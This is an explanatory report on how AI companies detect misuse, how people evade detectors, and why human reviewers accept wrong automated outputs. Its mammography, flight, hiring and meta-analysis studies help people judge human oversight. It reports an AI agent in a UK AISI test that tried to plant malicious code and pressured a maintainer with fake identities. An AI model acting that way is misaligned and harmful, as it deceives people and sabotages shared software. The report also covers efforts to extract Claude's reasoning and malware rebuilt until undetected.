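It is hard to tell how common structuring is, because successful evaders don't trigger a cash report. A bank employee who notices three deposits of $9,000 in one week can still file a suspicious activity report. But a grocer who deposits $9,000 whenever the safe is full leaves the same trail, and the employee can't tell from the amounts whether a customer is trying to avoid a cash report.

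### How AI developers find misuse

Companies that develop AI models have begun to publish accounts of the misuse they find. These accounts are useful but selective, because they cover only people a company caught and chose to write about, and the company has an interest in looking vigilant.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gets its leads on misuse from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. Investigators then work out what the user was doing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes cases that began in different ways. Internal detection tools led the company to an account behind about a thousand fake social media profiles aimed at Malaysian voters. Investigators found another operation,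 a network of some 70 fake news sites with heavy coverage of the Democratic Republic of Congo, while they were studying influence operations in the region.

It would help to know whether automated safeguards or investigations find more misuse. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it reports the accounts found by the two methods together. The accounts are also a subset of its bans, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail to study them.

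In a case from May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's investigators looked further, partly because the application presented the work as civilian while a military institute was due to carry it out. They discovered a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Finding it took both the automated signal and human curiosity. The company banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and such research can also lead to vaccines.

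It is harder to establish how long misuse went on before it was discovered. One researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, although the classifiers had confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models. In a case from August 2026, OpenAI did not say when the misuse began or what signal first drew its attention. Without such dates, an outsider can't tell whether a company stopped an operation early or near its natural end.

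Bans often don't keep people out. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, and Anthropic expected further attempts after it banned them. The ChatGPT user in the Tumbler Ridge case in Canada also had a second account after OpenAI banned the first.

People who return to a system after being exposed may change their methods. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that the company exposed in October 2024 and later found using its models again. The operation had relied heavily on AI-generated images, but when it returned it mostly produced text, including scripts for short videos. VIGINUM, a French government agency, observed that the operation's use of these images had fallen sharply since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The timing suggests that the operators were responding to exposure, though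 social media trends could have pushed them towards video anyway. They gained little from returning, since their main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025.

### What human judgement adds

Investigators can connect signals that mean little separately. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting a supposed research institute in Israel. Of the 36 articles investigators checked on the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site presented an Australian professor of food chemistry as an expert on migration. One article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently a machine translation from a Slavic language in which *svetofor* means traffic light.

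A badly translated phrase would not justify a ban by itself, but together with Russian-language instructions to hide the writer's origin, it helped to reveal an organised deception. OpenAI's models had not written the website's articles, so software that monitored only ChatGPT could not have flagged them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several companies' models. In an earlier case, OpenAI (2025) connected accounts used to develop malware to Russian-speaking criminals, partly because their users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

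People can also ask what an activity is for. Anthropic found a company that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps, where at least 25,000 people talked to them in two weeks. The apps claimed every profile was human. Anthropic says you could not see the deception, or how the company made money from it, in any single exchange. Someone seeking parts for a Russian weapons buyer may also send price requests that look ordinary.

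A human reviewer may also be harder to probe than an automated system, where an evader can submit many versions of a request and compare the results. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent more than twelve thousand requests, each testing a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. A human investigator would probably have become suspicious long before the last one. This advantage is plausible, but nobody in these cases measured it, and it disappears if each request goes to a different reviewer who doesn't know about the others.

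Investigators are few, however, and their work is slow. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. That figure excludes routine bans and cases the company kept private, but it suggests that a company can seldom investigate in this depth. If it investigated every flag for a rare harm this closely, it would spend nearly all its effort on innocent people.

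A good deception can also mislead human judgement. In 2024, OpenAI gave the Stop News operation a fairly high impact rating, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with several British websites. OpenAI lowered the rating after other researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to put their content on those sites.

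In July 2026, during a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used fake identities to pressure a human maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance.

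Dalvi and colleagues expected that detectors facing an adversary would always need regular human intervention. By this they mainly meant people improving the detector, for example by finding new kinds of evidence for it to use. The investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic could follow a lead across accounts and outside the platform. A clerk with five minutes to review one flagged file can do neither, so the investigators' successes are weak evidence that the clerk would catch a determined evader.

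### Better automation, and who pays for it

Defenders of automation have several answers to adaptive misuse that don't require a person to judge each case, the most obvious being to retrain the detector more often. This helps if engineers act faster than evaders, but evaders have also become faster. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected.

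Faster retraining also changes which side adapts to the other. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) drops the usual assumption that people adapt as soon as a rule changes. If the decision-maker updates its rule slowly compared with how fast people adapt, it leads and they respond to its rule. If it updates quickly, they lead and it responds to their behaviour. The paper finds conditions under which both sides prefer the decision-maker to follow.

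Constant retraining is hard on honest people, though. A bank could flag a customer in May for the same kind of deposits it accepted from her neighbour in March. If she asks why, the bank may have already replaced the version of the system that flagged her, so to give an accurate answer it would need to keep old versions and the data they used.

A customer who doesn't know a detection rule's threshold can't calculate how much to hide, so keeping the rule secret seems like an easier solution. But Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not robust, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its results. They also point out that transparency is desirable, and sometimes compulsory, when a system serves the public interest. They still accept that good performance may occasionally require secrecy.

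Keeping detection rules secret hurts honest customers more than professional fraudsters. A fraudster can open ten accounts, see which ones the bank flags and work out roughly where the threshold is. An honest customer is flagged once and learns only that something about her looked wrong, so she can't correct any mistake. A complete explanation would help her, but it would help the fraudster just as much. A reasonable compromise is to tell her which facts counted against her, such as three cash deposits in one week, and let her respond to them, but keep the exact threshold private. This reveals something about the rules, and a patient fraudster could combine many such explanations, but the risk seems worth taking when someone could lose their account or benefits.

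A decision-maker can also make the rule partly random. Dritsoula (2017) analyses strategies, including randomised ones, in a game where an attacker weighs the benefit of an attack against the loss from being detected, and the defender weighs correct detections against false alarms. The bank from the earlier example could toss a coin each day to choose between thresholds of 7,000 and 10,000. A customer who hides enough money to get down to 10,000 would escape only half the time, so hiding would be worth 300 instead of 600, and would pay only for customers with less than 11,500. On average, the bank would report 425 of the 500 customers with more than 10,000.

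It would also flag about 1,000 of the 2,000 honest customers, who would differ from the others only in the day they came. The bank could truthfully explain the coin toss to them, but it couldn't give any of them a reason based on their own conduct. This might be tolerable if a flag led only to a brief check, but it would be much harder to defend if the bank closed accounts because of a flag.

Another approach is to rely on signals that are hard to fake. If hiding money cost 0.6 per unit instead of 0.2, the band of successful evaders would shrink from 3,000 to 1,000 without any change to the threshold. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer whose message contains a link to malware. Removing the link would get the message past the filter but defeat its purpose. The decision-maker can explain such a signal openly, because knowing the rule doesn't make it much easier to evade.

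Evidence that is hard for a fraudster to fake may also be hard for an honest person to provide. A bank that demands years of payslips will deter some criminals but also exclude people who do casual work. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models two demographic groups whose scores can follow different patterns even among equally qualified people. When they do, a stricter threshold meant to offset gaming can reject a larger share of qualified people in one group than in the other.

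Anthropic now proposes to offer advanced biology capabilities only to trusted users. It argues that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent when the same knowledge serves both medicine and weapons. Under this proposal, access depends on a judgement about the person and their institution rather than the request. A scientist at a well-known university should qualify easily, but an independent researcher with equally good intentions may not.

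Finally, a company can layer several checks. If two detectors each miss 20 percent of harmful cases, and their misses are independent, only 4 percent will escape both. But if each also flags 1 percent of harmless cases, and either flag is enough, the two together will flag almost 2 percent of harmless cases. The misses are unlikely to be independent when an evader adapts to both detectors. If both examine only the size of a deposit, splitting a large deposit into smaller ones evades both. A second check helps most when it uses different evidence, such as a tip from another bank or a conversation with the customer. Adding a second check also makes flags harder to explain, because a customer who wants to challenge one needs to know which check raised it and what evidence that check used.

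## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

A second check catches more errors only if it doesn't miss the same ones as the first, whether the second check is software or a person. Suppose an insurer's software recommends 50 wrong refusals in every 1,000 claims, and a clerk who read each file without seeing the recommendation would catch 80 percent of them, leaving ten. In practice, the clerk has usually seen the recommendation before opening the file. If it leads the clerk to read less of the file, or to view the same invoice with more suspicion, more than ten wrong refusals will reach claimants, and the insurer may never learn how many.

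Engineers and psychologists were studying this problem in industrial plants and cockpits decades ago. They found several causes that need different remedies, though it is easy to treat them all as carelessness. A break helps a tired reviewer, for instance, but not one who is alert and has good reason to think the software is right.

### Watching a system that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched for faults. Designers who thought operators unreliable tried to replace them with automation, but still left operators the tasks that the designers couldn't automate, including noticing when the computer had gone wrong and taking over from it.

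People are bad at this kind of watching because their attention fades. Citing research from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She therefore wanted automatic alarms to do the watching, but this left the question of who would notice a broken alarm. Operators were commonly made to keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without taking in what they are. A clerk can likewise tick a box marked "file reviewed" without taking in the file.

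Complacency is a separate problem because it can affect someone who is fully awake. Bainbridge observed that operators won't monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. A clerk who has checked 500 refusals and found no errors has reasonably learned to expect the next one to be correct.

Checking also feels pointless when mistakes are rare. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong and a thorough check takes ten minutes, a reviewer will spend an average of more than 33 hours checking for each mistake found, and the other 199 checks will seem like a waste of time.

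Software agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands, can put their users in the same position by asking permission for each step. Suppose an agent asks 100 times a day and one request in 2,000 would do harm. The user will see a harmful request about once in 20 working days, after weeks of approving harmless ones. A high approval rate wouldn't prove that the user was careless, since nearly all requests deserve approval. A better measure is the share of harmful requests that the user refuses.

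Time pressure makes reviewers more likely to accept wrong outputs. Bainbridge pointed out that a computer can decide faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. In an office, the pressure usually comes from targets. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that deferring to the AI becomes rational when staff are short of time and questioning an output takes more time and effort than it seems to be worth.

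In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey brought together much of the research and explained both problems largely by where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one, because people tend to neglect a task that seems to be running well without them. It affects experts as well as beginners.

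Psychology only partly explains why reviewers accept wrong outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that technical, social and normative factors also contribute and can interact. At the insurer, the screen might show the score in large red type and hide the invoice behind three clicks, or a manager might require written reasons for overrides but not for approvals. Telling the clerk to be more alert would not change the screen or the manager's rule.

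### Missed events and wrong instructions

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether an automated aid makes people less watchful. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but assured them that the gauges and other instruments never were.

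The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls this an omission error, in which a person overlooks a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it. For example, a clerk makes an omission error by not noticing that the software's summary of a claim left out the plumber's report.

For another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Following such an instruction is a commission error, which means acting on a wrong output without checking it, or despite evidence against it. A clerk makes this error by refusing a claim because of a high score when the file contains nothing suspicious.

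The students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the others, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) presented the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits. The aid prevented more errors than it caused. It also changed which errors people made, so a manager who looked only at the total number of errors would have had no reason to investigate.

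On average, these students believed the aid's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. They still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones, so a belief that the aid was nearly perfect doesn't explain their behaviour. Distrust evidently doesn't guarantee that people check, and warnings may not either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians in another experiment followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable.

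People may make commission errors because they don't look at the other evidence, or because they look at it but give it less weight than the automated output. A screen that puts the evidence in front of them could help in the first case but would do little in the second, because they have already seen it.

Reviewers can't reliably report what they looked at. Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran a similar experiment with pilots of highly automated aircraft. When describing how they had reached their decisions, the pilots were likely to remember cues that they expected to see but that had not been there. A clerk who claims to have checked the date on an invoice may likewise sincerely remember a check that never happened.

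### The pull of a visible answer

A number or category that a person sees first tends to pull their own judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) measured how much wrong suggestions could influence radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for such findings. They believed an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

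| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that accuracy fell by almost half even in the very experienced group, which averaged more than 15 years of practice. Radiologists in the study also got faster as the session went on, perhaps because they were getting used to the task or looking less carefully.

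*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the study behind these percentages measured reactions to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product. The study also compared only right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have got right with no suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience offered more protection against AI errors. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, once with AI markings and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 63 percent of readings without the markings and 23 percent with them. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60 to 47 percent, and for very experienced readers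 it stayed at 63 percent. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. The markings may also have been easier to check than a BI-RADS category, which sums up a judgement about the whole image, because a reader can look directly at a marked blood vessel.

An automated answer can also change how sure people are without changing what they decide. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output and gave reasons for any changes. Residents who changed only their confidence mostly did so because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, while those who changed the category gave mixed reasons, and some had noticed a finding they had missed. If the AI and the resident had made the same mistake, the resident would become more certain of it.

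### A system that gets worse

A system that has worked well for years can get worse, for instance because the cases have changed or someone has altered its input data. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper calls the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

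The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it gave the right answer for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

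The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake there meant agreeing with it. Participants therefore agreed with the AI in about 42 percent of those cases, though they would have made some of those mistakes without it. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the AI had got worse. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

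Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so the recordings had not simply become harder. They often had the right answer and gave it up. In the last block, their final answers were 52 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Random guessing would have scored about 50 percent, because half of the recordings were normal.

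Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Some arithmetic shows why this would be a reasonable mistake. Suppose a doctor is right 80 percent of the time, the AI is right 96 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They can disagree in two ways:

- The AI is right and the doctor is wrong: 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2 percent of cases.
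- The AI is wrong and the doctor is right: 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2 percent of cases.

The AI is therefore right in six disagreements out of seven, and a doctor with no other information should defer to it. If the AI's accuracy drops to 50 percent, the doctor is right in four disagreements out of five, but will keep deferring if they still believe the 96 percent figure. The only warning is that disagreements rise from 22 percent of cases to 50 percent. The doctor could easily conclude that the cases had become harder, and over ten recordings might not notice the change at all.

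### Bias that no single case reveals

In the heart-sound trial, each recording had a correct answer that a skilled listener could hear. A biased recommendation can be harder to catch because it may look sensible in every individual case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 Americans to screen job applicants. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. The researchers had matched four qualified candidates for quality, two of them white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was clearly unqualified.

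Since each participant chose three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group by two to one. The researchers varied the bias in the recommendations participants saw. They based the moderate bias on tests of how three language models ranked such CVs, and made the severe bias total. The results for well-paid jobs were as follows.

| Simulated AI recommendations | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant favoured white candidates |
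|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderate bias in the AI's recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. They followed it in both directions, so their own prejudices can't account for the result. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Some participants who rated the recommendations as poor still changed their choices when the bias was severe. When participants took a test of unconscious associations before screening, they appeared to choose stereotype-defying candidates more often, by up to 13 percentage points, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

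In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson said that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless they were obvious. That is a little generous, because many participants followed the severe bias too. But for the participants, accepting a recommendation was a sensible way to choose between equally good candidates, and it gave nobody a worse shortlist. The injustice appeared only when someone counted the choices. The study is therefore weaker evidence on whether a recruiter would pass over a plainly better candidate because an AI recommended someone else.

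### Losing the ability to judge

A reviewer may also accept a wrong output because they no longer know enough to recognise it. Bainbridge described how operators' physical skills declined when a computer took over the controls, so that an experienced operator could become an inexperienced one. Knowledge that operators rarely used also became harder to recall. The plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and she worried particularly about the next generation, who would never have that practice.

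The same could happen at an insurer. A clerk who assessed water damage for ten years before the software arrived will know that a burst pipe leaves a different stain from a slow leak, but one who has only approved or rejected recommendations may never learn this. Bainbridge thought such knowledge develops only through use and feedback, which would make classroom training a poor substitute. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

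Operators also need to know what is happening when they step in. Those who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A reviewer who receives a case at the end, with a recommendation attached, has far less context.

Evidence from modern AI is more limited. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 study of endoscopists as a sign that doctors may lose skills after working with AI, but the study was observational and can't rule out other causes. Spatola reports from his own experiments that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their thinking. When the direct answers were later wrong, people who had come to rely on them were worse at detecting even obvious errors. His article, written for policymakers, gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

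Language models may add to the problem because they write fluently and confidently even when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that this worsens automation bias among clinicians, but the review found no studies that tested this directly.

### When explanations help

Having the system explain itself may not help reviewers spot faulty reasoning, because a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation. A reviewer may treat the explanation as further evidence, or take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* describes an experiment in which hundreds of clinicians used a deliberately biased AI to work out why patients had acute breathing problems. Their accuracy fell by eleven percentage points even though the AI explained its answers. Dovetail is a software company summarising other people's research,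 so the figure warrants some caution.

Explanations seem to help more when reviewers can check them easily. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when following them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a real incentive to look for mistakes. The research that Wilson and colleagues review similarly found that explanations are more valuable for difficult tasks, where a reviewer would otherwise have a lot of work to do, and that their effect also depends on the kind of explanation.

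An explanation can make an AI's output sound better founded without making it easier to check. Suppose an insurer's software refuses a claim for a burst pipe and cites clause 14 of the policy, which excludes flood damage. The clerk can read the clause in a few seconds and see that a burst pipe isn't a flood. If the explanation is instead that the claim resembles earlier frauds, the clerk would have to find those frauds and compare them with the claim, and will probably accept the refusal without checking.

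Even an accurate explanation covers only the information the system used. For example, an analyst could not tell from the ten numbers behind each of OCBC's explanations that the customer had just sold a car.

### Rejecting correct advice

People also reject automated advice that is right. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies call this algorithmic aversion, the opposite of automation bias. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions, while accepting wrong ones that fit what they already believe. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

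Seeing a system fail can make people trust it less than it deserves. The students in the flight experiment saw the aid make a few mistakes and underestimated its accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Bainbridge advised against staging computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting the system. But trust doesn't fall in proportion to the errors. In the heart-sound trial, participants' average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while its accuracy fell from 90 percent to zero.

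Doctors can make both mistakes. Hospital doctors override most drug interaction warnings, yet the radiologists in the mammography experiment often followed wrong suggestions. A plausible reason is that a drug alert interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a treatment and must do extra work to change it, whereas the radiologists saw a suggestion before they had decided anything. In both situations, the easiest option is to accept what is already on the screen, whether that is the doctor's chosen treatment or the suggestion shown to the radiologist.

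Telling reviewers to be more sceptical can create more mistakes than it corrects. Suppose a system gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and reviewers respond to a warning by overriding one output in five at random. They will correct ten mistakes and create 190 new ones. Reviewers need a way to tell wrong outputs from right ones, such as checking them against a document the system didn't see, and scepticism alone doesn't provide that.

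### How far the experiments apply to real work

Real reviewers could be better than these experiments suggest. Most of the experiments used students, trainees or volunteers, and a mistake harmed nobody. Wilson and colleagues paid their participants $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work. A professional recruiter has a reputation to protect and may later have to work with the person hired. An experienced doctor can also examine the patient, look up the history or ask a colleague, while someone classifying recordings on a laptop had no such options.

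Other differences suggest that reviewers accept more wrong outputs in practice than in experiments. Participants in the heart-sound trial worked in a quiet room and could replay each recording as often as they liked, while a doctor in a busy clinic is tired and has other patients waiting. The experiments were also too short to reproduce the complacency that builds up over months of good results.

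The error rates were unrealistic too. The supposed AI in the mammography experiment was wrong in 30 percent of the test cases, and the heart-sound AI was wrong in half. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them. If a deployed system were wrong once in a hundred cases, its users would have fewer chances to accept a wrong output but also less reason to stay alert. Every participant in the heart-sound trial also went through the blocks in the same order, so Schlicker and colleagues can't separate the effect of falling accuracy from the effect of the mismatched pictures in the last block.

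Even in an experiment, agreement with a wrong output doesn't prove that the output caused the mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted a response as automation bias when it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. This rule is reasonable, but it also counts mistakes the residents would have made without the AI. A comparison group that gets no suggestion can show how common those mistakes are.

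Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is hard to prove outside the laboratory because, for many decisions, nobody can establish what the unbiased outcome would have been. If an insurer's clerk agrees with 98 percent of the software's refusals, the software may be excellent or the clerk may have stopped reading the claims. The insurer can't tell which from its records. To find out, it would need someone who hasn't seen the software's scores to investigate a sample of the claims.

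## Whether adding a human improves the decision

With a sample of claims investigated in this way, the insurer could work out three rates: how often the software is wrong (e), how often the clerk overrides it when it is wrong (h), and how often the clerk overrides it when it is right (f). In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong output corrects it, and overriding a right one creates a mistake. The final mistakes are the wrong outputs that the clerk let through plus the right ones that the clerk changed:

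final error = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Without the clerk, the error rate would be e. The clerk therefore makes the results more accurate only if the corrections, eh, outnumber the new mistakes, (1 − e)f. This is the same as saying:

h ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e

Suppose the clerk overrides 60 percent of wrong outputs and 5 percent of right ones, so h is 12 times f.

| Software's error rate | Error rate with the clerk | How many times f must h be to break even? |
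|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 4 |
| 10% | 8.5% | 9 |
| 5% | 6.75% | 19 |
| 1% | 5.35% | 99 |

The clerk is equally skilled in every row, but as the software improves, there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to wrongly change. Once the software's error rate drops below about 7.7 percent, this clerk makes the results worse. This is the same base-rate problem as before, with wrong outputs in place of dangerous users. The clerk helps only if more than half of all overrides are correct, and when the software is wrong 5 percent of the time, only 39 percent are.

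If an insurer buys better software, its review stage may therefore start adding mistakes instead of removing them. The insurer would also have to measure h and f again, because people check a reliable system less. Both rates would probably fall, and the clerk's usefulness would depend on which fell faster.

The clerk could instead ignore the software and decide every claim alone. If the clerk gets 15 percent of claims wrong, the final error rate will be 15 percent, however good the software is. To do better than either the software or the clerk alone, the clerk has to know when to defer to the software.

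### People, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, an AI performed alone, and the two performed together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as the insurer's clerk does.

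To compare such different tasks, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse by 0.23 than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, a small but statistically significant effect.

The relevant comparison depends on what the organisation did before. A welfare agency that gives its caseworkers a risk score for the first time needs to know whether they decide better with it than without it, and the average result is encouraging. An insurer that adds a clerk to an automated process needs to know whether the clerk and the software together do better than the software alone. The first result is not evidence for human oversight, because it doesn't show whether adding a person improves on the software.

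The averages also combine two very different results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

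The AI got 27 of every 100 cases wrong in both tasks. In the bird task, participants using the AI got ten wrong, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its mistakes. In the hotel review task, they got 31 wrong, so they introduced more mistakes than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. This makes sense, because someone who can't recognise a fake review can't tell when the AI has missed one.

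People and AI together did worst on tasks that required choosing from a fixed set of options, as most consequential decisions do, falling short of the better performer by 0.27. On tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, the combination showed a gain of 0.19, but there were too few of these tasks to rule out chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference.

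The studies are now more than three years old, and their results may have been changing even over the period they cover. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about overseeing AI, notes that the analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review of 420 papers that updates itself as new studies appear. In the results dated 26 October 2026, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35, so more capable AI has evidently not solved the problem. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced that gap to 0.20.

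The update also casts some doubt on the earlier review's most hopeful finding. People did much better with AI than alone when the AI was stronger than they were, but not when they were stronger. If that holds, being better than the AI doesn't guarantee that a person will gain from its advice. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers warn that these experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

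AI agents carried out almost all of this second review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. They excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the update provides little evidence about the fraud scores and risk scores that many agencies rely on.

### Two experiments on oversight

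Most of these experiments tested whether AI helps people perform a task. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre came closer to testing lawmakers' hope that a human will stop an AI from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers asked 528 Italians and Germans to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, so it strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. A "fair" version left both out.

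Next, 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources chose between pairs of these applicants, with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The researchers paid participants according to how well an applicant they had chosen performed. Participants were also told plainly that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and that relying on the fair one would not.

Participants were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one, but they followed neither very much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Without an AI, participants favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce participants' existing bias over nationality.

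A sceptical reviewer is not necessarily a safeguard against an AI's bias. In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals resisted the AI's advice in most individual choices but still reproduced its bias. A recommendation that changes only a few choices in each hundred will shift the totals if it always pushes in the same direction. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals distrusted the AI rather than deferring to it, and that this did not prevent the discrimination.

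Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. This probably overstates the harm of overriding a real hiring tool, because the researchers had trained the AI on the same applicants it later rated, while a real tool has to rate applicants who were not in its training data.

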